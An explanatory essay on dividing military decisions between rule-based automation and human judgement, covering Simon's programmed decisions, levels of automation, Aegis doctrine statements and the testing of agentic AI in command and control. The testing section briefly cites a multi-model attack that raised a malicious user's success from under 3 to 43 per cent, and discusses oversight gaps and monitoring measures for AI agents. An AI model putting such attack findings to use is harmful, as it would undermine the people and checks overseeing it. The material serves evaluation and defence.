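# Automating the rule-based parts of defence decisions and training human judgement for the rest

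## What does it mean to automate the rules and train people for the rest?

One proposal for using software in defence, including artificial intelligence (AI), is to have machines take over rule-based decisions piece by piece, as they become good enough at each, and to give officers and soldiers more training and experience in judgement. A supply clerk who orders brake parts when the shelf runs low is making a rule-based decision, because a written rule settles the matter once someone has counted the parts. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do when no rule settles the case or when several rules conflict. A brigade commander has to use judgement when two battalions each need ammunition and there is only enough for one attack.

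Most military decisions involve a series of steps, some routine and some hard, so whole decisions can't be neatly sorted into those to automate and those to leave to people.

### A decision as a chain of steps

A common military description of decision-making has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, a paper for NATO by the Dutch defence researchers Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, explains each step. Observing means gathering sensor data and reports and checking that an event really happened. Orienting means working out what the observations mean, including what an opponent intends. Deciding means predicting how each option would turn out and picking one. Acting either changes something in the world or passes an order to a subordinate unit, which then starts its own cycle.

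When an unknown object approaches a frigate, the radar picks it up, an operator or a program classifies it as a missile or an airliner, the officers weigh which weapon to use and at what range, one of them chooses, and a launcher fires. A person can perform any of these five steps, and in principle so can a machine, or the two together. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built a model for system designers in which they can automate gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out separately, and each to a different extent. They also warned that automation changes the work people do and can give them new coordination tasks, so the operator's job rarely stays the same apart from the part that was automated.

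Larger decisions on land move more slowly and involve a whole staff. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, sets out seven steps from receiving a mission to producing orders. In the middle steps, the staff develops several courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same task, each stating which forces do what, when and where. The staff then analyses and compares the plans and brings them to the commander for approval. Software could draft the plans while the commander still approves them, or the staff could draft them and use software to compare them.

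Kerbusch and his co-authors describe one such division for choosing targets. Suppose a commander wants to cut an adversary's income from oil. Software searches imagery and intelligence reports for wells, refineries and pipelines, and an analyst checks what it found. A second program ranks the targets by the effect that hitting each would have, and the force commander gives final approval. The program cannot rank the targets until someone has stated how much each effect is worth. Kerbusch and his colleagues see this as an advantage because it forces decision-makers to be explicit about their preferences.

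### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

The standard terms for distinguishing rule-based steps from those that need judgement come from the American economist Herbert Simon. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he called decisions programmed "to the extent that they are repetitive and routine", so that an organisation has a definite procedure for them and need not think through each case afresh. Non-programmed decisions are novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon regarded the two as ends of a continuum.

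A task is "programmed" here if its steps are specified in advance, whether people or a computer carry them out. In their 1960s essay *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, Klahr and Leavitt use the example of a factory payroll before computers. The company specified each operation, assigned it to a clerk and fixed the order of work, so the clerks were already following a program. A computer could later replace them fairly easily because the hard part, writing the procedure down, was already done.

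According to Simon, a decision may lack a set procedure because the problem is new, because its structure is elusive, or because it is "so important that it deserves a custom-tailored treatment". The last reason can apply even when someone could write a rule, so it leaves room for the view that people have a duty to keep some decisions for themselves, whatever machines can do.

Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, made the continuum usable for system designers. They took Simon's three phases of a decision (noticing a problem, devising possible solutions and choosing one) and asked whether a rule could handle each phase. If rules cover all three, a machine can take the whole decision. If they cover only one or two, the decision is semi-structured, and the machine and the manager divide it between them.

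Gorry and Morton also saw that the line between decisions that rules can handle and those that need judgement moves over time. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager whose skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did it better than most people could, on average and for standard items. Gorry and Morton did not expect managers to run out of problems to work on, because "for every one we solve there are ten to turn our attention to". The piece-by-piece part of the military proposal is essentially this observation applied to armed forces. Their paper more or less takes for granted that the freed time goes to harder problems, which is a separate claim.

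### A request for resupply

Stock control shows the line between applying rules and using judgement. Walsh (2026), in *Distribution Requirements Planning*, an article by a lieutenant who runs maintenance for a U.S. Army engineer battalion, describes how the Army's supply software calculates which spare parts a unit should hold, how many, and the stock level at which to reorder. Ammunition planning is similar. Under the U.S. Army's munitions manual, *ATP 4-35* (2023), managers estimate how much ammunition will be fired over a period, subtract what the unit already holds, and adjust for any limits on resupply. The subtraction requires no judgement, though the estimate may.

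Suppose that two battalions each expect to fire 900 shells over three days and each hold 400. Together they need 1,000 more, but the depot can deliver only 600. The Army then rations shells using a controlled supply rate, which *Computing Controlled Supply Rate*, an Army course text, defines as the rate of consumption that the available ammunition, transport and facilities can support. This rate can also be calculated, but it doesn't settle how to divide the shells between the battalions. An even split gives each 300. If one battalion attacks at dawn while the other guards a quiet road, an even split may ruin the attack, but if the enemy comes down the quiet road, favouring the attack may look worse. Army doctrine therefore treats the redistribution of critical munitions as "an operational decision" that needs input from the combat commander whom the supplies support.

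Someone could also write a rule for the shortage, such as "the main attack comes first". People would then need judgement to write the rule and to notice when it does not fit. Walsh's suggestion for spare parts similarly combines a rule with human judgement. At present a unit may wait months for a part from the manufacturer while the same part sits unused in another unit's container. Walsh wants software to find the part and request its transfer, but recognises that the owning unit may then run short. To prevent foreseeable shortages, the software would calculate a minimum stock that other units could not draw on. The owning commander could also refuse a transfer because of an upcoming mission, so a person would still decide when the answer depends on what the unit is about to do.

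### Written rules and learned patterns

Software can carry out its share in two ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) distinguishes programs that follow a fixed if–then–else structure, and so return the same output for the same input, from systems that weigh probabilities and make a best guess. The reorder rule is of the fixed kind. Many systems of the second kind learn from data. For example, engineers show a program many labelled images of trucks and tanks, and the program adjusts itself until it can tell them apart, without anyone writing down what distinguishes a tank. Language models also learn from data. They train on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and use other software to carry out tasks.

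The distinction between rule-based decisions and judgement does not closely match the one between fixed-rule software and learned systems, because applying a rule can itself require a learned system. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. One such order might be "fire on tanks outside the protected zone", which is a simple if–then rule. The rule determines the decision once the facts are known, but establishing the facts can be the hard part. Somebody or something has to identify the shape in the picture as a tank, and that may take a learned system.

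The two kinds of software also fail in different ways. An inspector can read a fixed rule and find the case that its writer forgot. A learned system has no such written rules to check, and Cummings calls data-driven systems brittle because they may fail in a situation only slightly different from those in their training data. The specific limits that Cummings reported in 2017 were those of that year's technology, but learned systems still need to be tested on unfamiliar cases.

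### Who acts and who watches

A separate choice is what the person does while the software runs. A decision-support system sorts information or recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. Under supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, it acts with nobody able to intervene at the time. If the operator does nothing, no action follows from a decision-support system's recommendation, but a missile system under supervisory control still fires.

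The same algorithm can be used in any of these arrangements, which is one reason debates about "autonomous weapons" get confused. American policy defines its categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and there is no agreed international definition. The popular phrase "human in the loop" does not help much. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, objects that it implies continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack, and prefers to speak of human judgement in authorising force before deployment. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends specifying which of a system's functions are autonomous and within what limits. This makes sense if a decision really is a chain of steps. A ship's defences,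 for example, might identify threats automatically but leave the decision to fire to an officer.

The American definitions are being revised. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. CSIS wants the new definition to cover both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

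### The proposal in its two halves

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (War on the Rocks, 11 January 2021), DeWees, Umphres and Tung give the clearest military statement of the proposal. All three were U.S. Air Force officers, and two held doctorates in decision science, the study of how people choose and how they could choose better. They ask which steps of a life-and-death choice people and algorithms should each perform, and reject the question of which of the two should make the choice.

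They count four steps. A pilot hunting an anti-aircraft missile battery first lists the alternatives, say an attack from long range or a riskier one from close in. Next come the possible results of each: the battery destroyed or not, the pilot alive or not. The third step is to estimate how likely each result is under each alternative. The fourth is the value trade-off, which puts the destruction of the battery and the loss of lives on a single scale so that one can be weighed against the other. Arithmetic does the rest. The expected value of an alternative $a$ is

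$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the pilot chooses $a$, and $U(o)$ is the worth of that outcome. The rational choice is the alternative with the highest total.

The first half of the proposal gives the first three steps to machines, with occasional human input, and reserves the fourth for people. In one of the article's examples, a commander values sinking an enemy aircraft carrier at 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet at −500. In an illustration with invented probabilities, plan A has a 50 per cent chance of sinking the carrier and risks no jet, so it scores 500. Plan B has an 80 per cent chance but certainly loses one jet, so it scores 800 − 500 = 300, and the machine recommends A. If the commander valued losing the jet at −200 instead, plan B would score 600 and the machine would recommend it, even though the forecasts were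 the same.

To train people for the rest, DeWees and colleagues want military education to cover decision science "rigorously and repeatedly", including the steps above and the biases that distort intuitive choice, such as overconfidence and committing more resources to a failing effort. They also want commanders to practise stating what they would risk, and for what, in terms as blunt as a 12 per cent chance that a subordinate will not survive the mission.

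Their division between machine and human work does not quite match the one between rules and judgement. Estimating the odds of a close attack is not simply a matter of following rules, yet they assign it to machines because they think people are bad at it. A bigger difficulty is that a value trade-off becomes a rule once a commander has expressed it in points. The article welcomes this because commanders can set the values in advance and the system can then act at machine speed, even in their absence. Commanders still exercise judgement, but they do so before anyone knows exactly what the case will look like. As a safeguard, the article proposes that they should remain able to change the values. It claims that such numbers would convey a leader's wishes better than the most careful rules of engagement, but it does not test that claim.

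Supporters of the wider proposal cite speed, competition with China and Russia, people's weakness at estimating probabilities, and the time that automation could free for harder problems. Critics worry that software will fail in unfamiliar conditions or carry over biases from its training data. People may follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or miss something because the machine gave no alert (automation bias), or they may reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Officers may also learn their trade through routine work, so automating it could lead to deskilling, in which they lose a skill or never acquire it. If AI becomes able to exercise judgement too, there would no longer be a practical reason to automate only the rules. Some people hold that humans should make certain decisions however well machines perform.

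## How can an armed force tell which parts of a decision are ready to automate?

Engineers, economists and psychologists have proposed tests for whether a step in a decision is ready to automate. The tests are based on the kind of thinking the step requires, the data and values behind it, and how automating it affects the person who does the rest of the work. A step can pass one test and fail another, so a force would be unwise to rely on only one.

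### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human work into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Cummings added expertise as a fourth level, related all four to uncertainty, and illustrated them mostly with examples from flying.

Keeping an aircraft steady is a skill. The pilot reads the dials, compares the aircraft's actual state with the intended one and adjusts the controls within seconds, and with enough training this becomes automatic. An autopilot runs the same loop using equations. If the sensors are good, skills are the easiest level to automate, because the loop repeats constantly and engineers can describe it mathematically.

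When a fire light comes on, the pilot first stabilises the aircraft and then opens the manual to find the right procedure. Finding the procedure follows if–then rules, which makes it a good candidate for automation. This step gets harder when several faults occur together and the pilot has to interpret the procedures.

People need knowledge-based reasoning when the rules don't fit the situation. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 just after take-off from New York. The captain had to picture the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, imagine what would happen if he tried for a nearby airport, and decide what to do. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Experts build on this kind of reasoning but do it quickly, without comparing every alternative. Cummings regards the ability to cope with extreme uncertainty as a hallmark of expertise.

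Uncertainty is the more useful of her two additions because it explains why the same task can be easy to automate in one place and hard in another. Navigation follows rules everywhere, but it is more uncertain for a driverless car, which has to predict what every nearby cyclist will do next, than for a drone, which has maps, reliable sensors and few obstacles. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, could follow a rule to land itself if it lost contact with its operators, but nobody had shown that it could reason through every situation it might meet.

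Weapons tasks also differ in how much uncertainty they involve. Many countries own missiles that can hit a fixed target on a military base. But in 2017 Cummings judged that a drone could not confirm from live images that it had found a particular person and that firing would kill nobody else. That may have changed, but an armed force can still ask how much uncertainty a step involves before automating it.

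The levels are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Flight 1549 was an ordinary departure that skills and rules could handle until the bird strike. *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) offers the framework as a way for people from different technical backgrounds to think about dividing work between humans and machines. That aim seems about right, because the framework gives officers and engineers a shared vocabulary but doesn't specify when a step becomes safe to hand over to a machine.

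### Data and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting fuel use. They use "judgement" to mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Lindsay illustrates the difference with a weather forecast in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

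How suitable a task is for automation then depends on whether there is plenty of relevant, reliable data and whether the judgement is easy enough for someone to define in advance what to do under which conditions. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a military example for each combination of data and judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
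| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Logistics and administration are suited to automation because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure. In intelligence and planning, sensors and reports supply a lot of data, but it can be hard to interpret, and someone has to notice if it stops being relevant when the mission changes. Software has least to offer in strategy and command, where information is poor and people disagree about aims.

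A force that automates every decision with a written rule is most likely to make mistakes in the top right cell. A targeting system with a clear objective may still fire on civilians or friendly troops because its training data contained too few similar examples. The order to fire on tanks outside a protected zone belongs in this cell if the enemy uses vehicles that were missing from the training images.

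A task can also move between cells. Years of garrison records may predict a unit's demand for brake parts very well but be little help in predicting its demand in the first week of a war. The reorder rule stays the same, but the relevant data become sparse.

Goldfarb and Lindsay use economics to argue that AI will increase the demand for human judgement, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. AI makes predictions easier to produce, so armed forces will make more of them, and for each one somebody has to decide how much the possible outcomes matter. They see precedents in military history, where engines and modern weapons automated much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks later automated much of the observing. Both changes created more human work elsewhere, including in larger headquarters.

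When a commander can specify a judgement beforehand, as DeWees and colleagues propose, authority moves up the chain of command. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so the developer of a diagnostic program could build the treatment in. But diabetes and depression vary so much between patients that a doctor still has to decide each time. Where military cases vary this much, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior personnel to make more of the difficult decisions, drawing on some understanding of both local politics and the software.

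This supports the training half of the proposal, but the training won't necessarily happen just because human judgement has become more valuable. The argument also holds only as long as people judge better than machines would, or have some other reason to keep doing the judging. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), which makes the case at greater length, adds that war may not provide the good data and clear judgement that commercial AI depends on.

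### How much of each step to automate

Both tests so far concern the task. A third, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, brings in the operator. A designer sets a level of automation for each of their four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action. For decisions and actions, the levels run as follows:

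1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

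A frigate's crew might let software search the sky and classify contacts almost unaided, have it suggest one weapon (level 4), and require an officer's approval before launch (level 5). Moving the launch up only one level, to level 6, would cross from decision support to supervisory control.

Parasuraman and his colleagues choose levels of automation by looking first at how each would affect the operator. Their main criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is, how serious its errors would be and how easily it fits with other systems. This order makes sense because a reliable classifier can still leave an officer unable to tell when it has gone wrong, though a buyer would probably start with reliability.

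Experiments suggest that an intermediate level of automation is not necessarily the safe choice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that, in a simulated control task, people and a computer generating options together performed significantly worse than either did alone. When the computer selected among the options, operators had less work and better situation awareness, but results improved only slightly.

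Automation tends to improve routine performance but make recovery harder when it fails, according to research reviewed in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Designers therefore have to ask how often the automation will fail and who will be there when it does.

Researchers disagree about how well the model predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning share fellow researcher David Kaber's concern that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems really do. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Even if Wickens is right, an armed force would do better to use the scale to describe the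 options and then test them with its own operators.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. A headquarters handles 1,000 cases of one kind. In 980 of them the situation is familiar, and in 20 it is not. An error in a familiar case costs 1 unit, and an error in an unfamiliar case costs 20. If $e_f$ and $e_u$ are the error rates in familiar and unfamiliar cases, the weighted cost is

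$$C = 980\,e_f + 20 \times 20\,e_u$$

People err in 5 per cent of familiar cases and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so the expected harm from their errors is 49 + 80 = 129. The machine errs in 1 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so the expected harm from its errors is 9.8 + 240 = 249.8.

The machine makes far fewer mistakes, about 22 against 53, but they cost almost twice as much in total because 12 of them fall in unfamiliar cases, where each mistake costs much more. A supplier who quoted only the machine's average accuracy of nearly 98 per cent would therefore mislead the buyer, even though the figure is true. If an error in an unfamiliar case cost less than about five times as much as an ordinary one, the machine would be the better choice even on its own. This is one reason to start with spare parts rather than missiles.

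The force can also divide the work by having the machine refer to people any cases it doesn't recognise. The table shows what happens if it correctly refers 16 of the 20.

| Arrangement | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 49 | 80 | 129 |
| The machine decides everything | 9.8 | 240 | 249.8 |
| The machine refers 16 unfamiliar cases; people err in 20% of them | 9.8 | 112 | 121.8 |
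| The same, but people are out of practice and err in 30% | 9.8 | 144 | 153.8 |
| The same, but training has cut their error to 10% | 9.8 | 80 | 89.8 |

Dividing the work is only slightly better than leaving it all to people. If people err in 20 per cent of the cases they receive, each unfamiliar case that the machine refers to them reduces the total by 8 units, so the total is $249.8 - 8k$ when it refers $k$ of them. If it refers only 15, the total is 129.8, which is no better than leaving every case to people. The machine's excellent record on the 980 familiar cases therefore helps only if it also recognises at least four in five of the unfamiliar ones.

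It would therefore be better to have the machine refer doubtful cases to a person. Each familiar case it refers by mistake adds only 0.04 units, so 200 needless referrals add no more than one unfamiliar case that it fails to refer. In practice, referrals also take up officers' time, and someone who has just approved 200 easy cases may approve the hard one without checking it properly.

Learned systems are brittle outside their training data, which makes it hard for them both to decide unfamiliar cases and to recognise them as unfamiliar. A program that mistakes a new kind of decoy for a missile may also give that answer a high confidence score, and so not refer the case to a person. Designers therefore can't rely entirely on confidence scores. They also need to set limits outside the program, such as a list of the places, seasons and types of equipment for which they have tested it.

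The referral rate is also hard to measure. Suppose the headquarters ran a trial of 1,000 cases and got exactly these results, with 16 of the 20 unfamiliar cases referred. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 58 to 92 per cent. The break-even point of roughly 76 per cent lies well inside that range, so the trial couldn't establish whether this handover was a good idea. The testers would have to find or construct many more unfamiliar cases than ordinary work supplies.

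The last two rows vary the officers' error rate. If lack of practice raised it from 20 to 30 per cent, the total would be 129.8 even with a machine that referred all 20 unfamiliar cases, slightly worse than never having automated. Whether officers lose skill in this way is an empirical question, but in this example a rise of 10 percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit of automating. If training instead cut the error rate to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 89.8, the same as with perfect referral and officers still at 20 per cent. A force that can't make its software better at recognising unfamiliar cases could therefore get the same benefit by training its officers better.

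### The work that remains changes

The division in the example assumes that a task can move from a person to a machine without changing anything around it. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which engineers used to divide work. Dekker and Woods argue that such lists can't improve coordination between people and automation, because automation changes what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together.

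Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning system in which one program works out supply, another proposes strikes, another plans reconnaissance, and a coordinating program merges the results. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the plans may assume different positions and timings for the same units. In an ordinary headquarters, the officers responsible would have talked to one another and might well have caught the conflict. Automation removed that conversation without anyone noticing, because nobody had listed it as a task.

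The objection applies to some tasks more than others. *To automate or not to automate*, a later paper on dividing work between people and machines, accepts that the older classifications gave little guidance on how or why to allocate a particular task, but maintains that some tasks can go to a machine with no overt effect on the operator. Calculating a reorder level for brake parts is plausibly one of them.

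Dekker and Woods rule out measuring people and machines separately and then adding up the results, as the example above did at first. The 20 per cent error rate came from people who handled all 1,000 cases. People who see only the referred cases are doing a different job, and their error rate is unknown until it is measured. A fair trial would compare the old arrangement with the whole new one, after staff have worked in the new one long enough for their habits to change.

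### War as a place for automation

Lindsay's own objection, made in 2023, goes beyond individual tasks. He argues that commercial AI works because it operates among stable institutions. Companies share technical standards, collect data in consistent forms, obey the same courts and know roughly what their customers want. War breaks out where this order has failed. The enemy lies, the situation changes and people on the same side disagree about the aims.

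He takes eight conditions that favour machine learning, set out by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and checks whether war meets them. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, and clear feedback on clear goals. It shouldn't require long chains of reasoning from background knowledge, detailed explanations of each decision, or special physical skill. Some error should be tolerable, and what the machine learns should not change quickly.

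Lindsay finds that war meets few of these conditions. Commanders expect their staff to justify an assessment, and a court martial may later examine the reasons for a decision. War seems to meet the condition about tolerance of error most easily, since commanders accept that some bombs miss, but that tolerance disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Lindsay also notes that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will undermine the condition about change, which is one of those AI depends on.

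His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that the software would have to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. Programmers normally made military software reliable by fixing it while it was in use, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. He also thought a mathematical proof of correctness would not solve the problem, because no one could specify what the software was supposed to do.

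Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, and Lindsay grants that newer systems are less brittle. Some of the eight conditions, such as the one about chains of reasoning, are also dated because they describe machine learning as it stood in 2017. The points about testing and about an enemy who changes the problem remain more relevant. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change the problem and perhaps to corrupt the training data.

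If war raised the number of unfamiliar cases in the worked example from 20 to 100 in every 1,000, with every error rate unchanged, people alone would score 445, where lower is better. The machine with referral, still recognising four unfamiliar cases in five, would score 569. It was slightly better than people alone in peacetime, but the rise in unfamiliar cases would make it clearly worse.

Lindsay still sees a place for automation in armed forces. Armies are institutions with doctrine, standard procedures and forms, and he thinks automation is more likely to succeed where work is more institutionalised. He considers logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis more promising than combat, though he expects even routine staff work to still need judgement. His objection is therefore most useful as a further test. Before automating a step, a force should ask which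 rules and records make it predictable, and whether those will survive the first weeks of a war.

### Testing before and after the handover

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War announced Agent Network, a system in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent here is a language model that has memory and access to other software and pursues a goal through many steps. The department promised rigorous testing. In a paper published that August, Richard and colleagues examined how far such a promise can be relied on. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts.

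Richard and colleagues organise the problem around an assurance case, the reasoned case for trusting a system in use. It contains claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims outside the tests. In the example above, the claim might be that the machine and the staff together will cost less than 129 per 1,000 cases. Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the argument, because agents weaken all the assumptions behind established methods. Those methods assume that testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance, that its behaviour and goals stay stable, that testers can learn something about the whole by testing its parts, and that a person can supervise it.

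One scenario shows the problem with describing behaviour in advance. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups similar actions and samples one from each group would file both under "reassign a unit", test the maintenance move, and approve the other without testing it.

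An armed force has to state narrowly what an agent can do before handing it part of a decision. Makers of driverless cars state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test it against that description. Richard and colleagues propose a similar "mission envelope" that limits an agent to a given role under stated conditions, though they admit that a battlefield with an enemy on it is much harder to describe than a road. Testers could check whether an agent can "recommend transfers of spare parts within one brigade in peacetime", but "support logistics" is too broad to test.

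Within the envelope, testers should check the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, since a sensible recommendation may come from the wrong database. A separate program can block certain actions unless a person has authorised them. Testers also need to run the same task many times from the same starting point, because an agent's results vary. Without that baseline, nobody can tell later whether the agent's behaviour has changed or is still varying within its usual range.

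Armed forces also have to test the assembled system. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, a malicious user succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent of attempts against each of two models separately, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them.

A good test result can stop being valid after a task has been handed to an automated system. An update to the model is an obvious reason to test again, but agents can also change without an update because they store information from earlier work. In another of the scenarios, a system tracks ships across successive watches and passes on its own inferences along with the sensor observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. The system no longer behaves like the one that passed, but current practice doesn't prompt a new test because no one has installed anything new.

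One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system exactly as the testers approved it. Staff periodically feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. If the answers differ too much, the force re-examines the system before continuing to rely on it. For planned updates, the force can decide in advance which small changes are allowed and which test results each larger change would invalidate. Where no test can settle a doubt, Richard and colleagues would put an expiry date on the approval and make a named person or office responsible for it. They would also record how often officers reject the machine's recommendations and why, since near-universal approval may mean either that the machine is very good or that nobody is checking.

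Most of these methods are proposals. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and how testers describe their methods, rather than from their own tests. Many of the remedies are untried in military command. They did not assess how to show that human supervision works, which they call the largest gap. They also do not know how much a system's behaviour should change before a force retests it, returns to an earlier version or withdraws it.

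Withdrawing a system may be harder than it sounds. In the worked example, a force whose officers had fallen out of practice would have a cost of 153.8 per 1,000 cases, compared with 129 before it automated. Switching the machine off would raise the cost further until the officers had relearned the work. They now err in 30 per cent of unfamiliar cases, so even if they still handled familiar ones as well as before, deciding everything themselves would cost 49 + 120 = 169. A plan for reversing a handover therefore has to include enough continuing practice for the staff to take the work back.

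## Which defence decisions do machines already make or prepare?

Armed forces have automated most in supply, where a rule is often enough to make the decision, and in defending ships against missiles, where a person may be too slow. Machines prepare much of the decision when choosing targets, and people approve the strike. Office work at headquarters has changed least, although much of it looks routine.

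### Supply, transport and maintenance

Deciding when to reorder a brake part takes one rule and one number. Planners moving an army overseas do similar arithmetic on a far larger scale. They have to know what each unit is bringing, where it starts, where it must be and by when, and which ships, aircraft and ports can handle the load.

During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American planners used a program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) to check whether the available transport could carry out a movement plan on time. If it couldn't, they changed the plan and ran the check again. According to Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours plans that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded it, said that DART alone had repaid 30 years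 of its spending on AI. DARPA had an interest in saying so, but the time saving is easy to believe, because the problem consists of many simple constraints. DART couldn't determine which division should arrive first if that depended on what the enemy would do.

Newer tools do similar work. NATO and its members already use a maritime availability database and a system for air-to-air refuelling, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026).

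Maintenance has been slower to change. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it first. The Pentagon made this its policy in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the military services had made limited progress and did not consistently measure the results.

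### A warship's doctrine statements

Aegis, the combat system on more than 80 U.S. Navy warships, connects a ship's radar to its weapons. The radar can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A central computer responds to them by applying if–then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. The defence analyst Paul Scharre watched a crew use these rules in a simulator at the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and his book *Army of None* (2018) explains how they work.

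Preparation starts months before the ship sails. A board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis drafts the statements based on the mission, the region and the likely threats. An invented example is "If an object approaches from a given direction, lower and faster than any airliner, and doesn't answer the ship's identification signal, engage it as a missile." The captain approves the statements. When the ship reaches its area, the crew disables the weapons and runs the statements against the real traffic there to check whether anything harmless would set them off.

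A captain can leave the weapons on manual or activate statements of three kinds, which give the computer more and more of the work.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracked object | Prepares the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Must still act before anything fires |
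| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the conditions | Can step in to stop it |

Once a statement is active, the computer compares each tracked object with the statement's conditions. If an object meets them, the computer prepares or orders the shot, depending on the setting. The captain can combine settings, for example Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond. Even on Auto-Special, no missile can leave the ship until an officer turns a key that lets power reach the weapons.

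The crew in the simulator took less than a minute to fire manually at a single target. Semi-Auto mode cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special mode took only a few seconds. An officer kept a hand on the key and disabled the weapons again as soon as each missile launched. On the last run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight.

The seconds that automation saves may not matter against one missile. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the centre, told Scharre that manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, and if they are also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats, they can miss cruise missiles coming in from several directions. Speed is a very good argument for automation here, because a crew relying on manual control may not fire at all.

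The captain still uses judgement in approving the statements and deciding when to activate them. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorised in writing, may activate them. Galluch had spent months at a time in the Gulf with statements tested and ready but none active. Aegis is probably the system in service closest to what DeWees and colleagues propose, except that the captain sets if–then rules instead of points. Aegis crews are careful partly because an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

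In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre disagrees with people who cite Aegis as proof that fully autonomous weapons are nothing new. He says the comparison would hold only if the crew switched the ship to Auto-Special, turned it towards enemy territory and got off.

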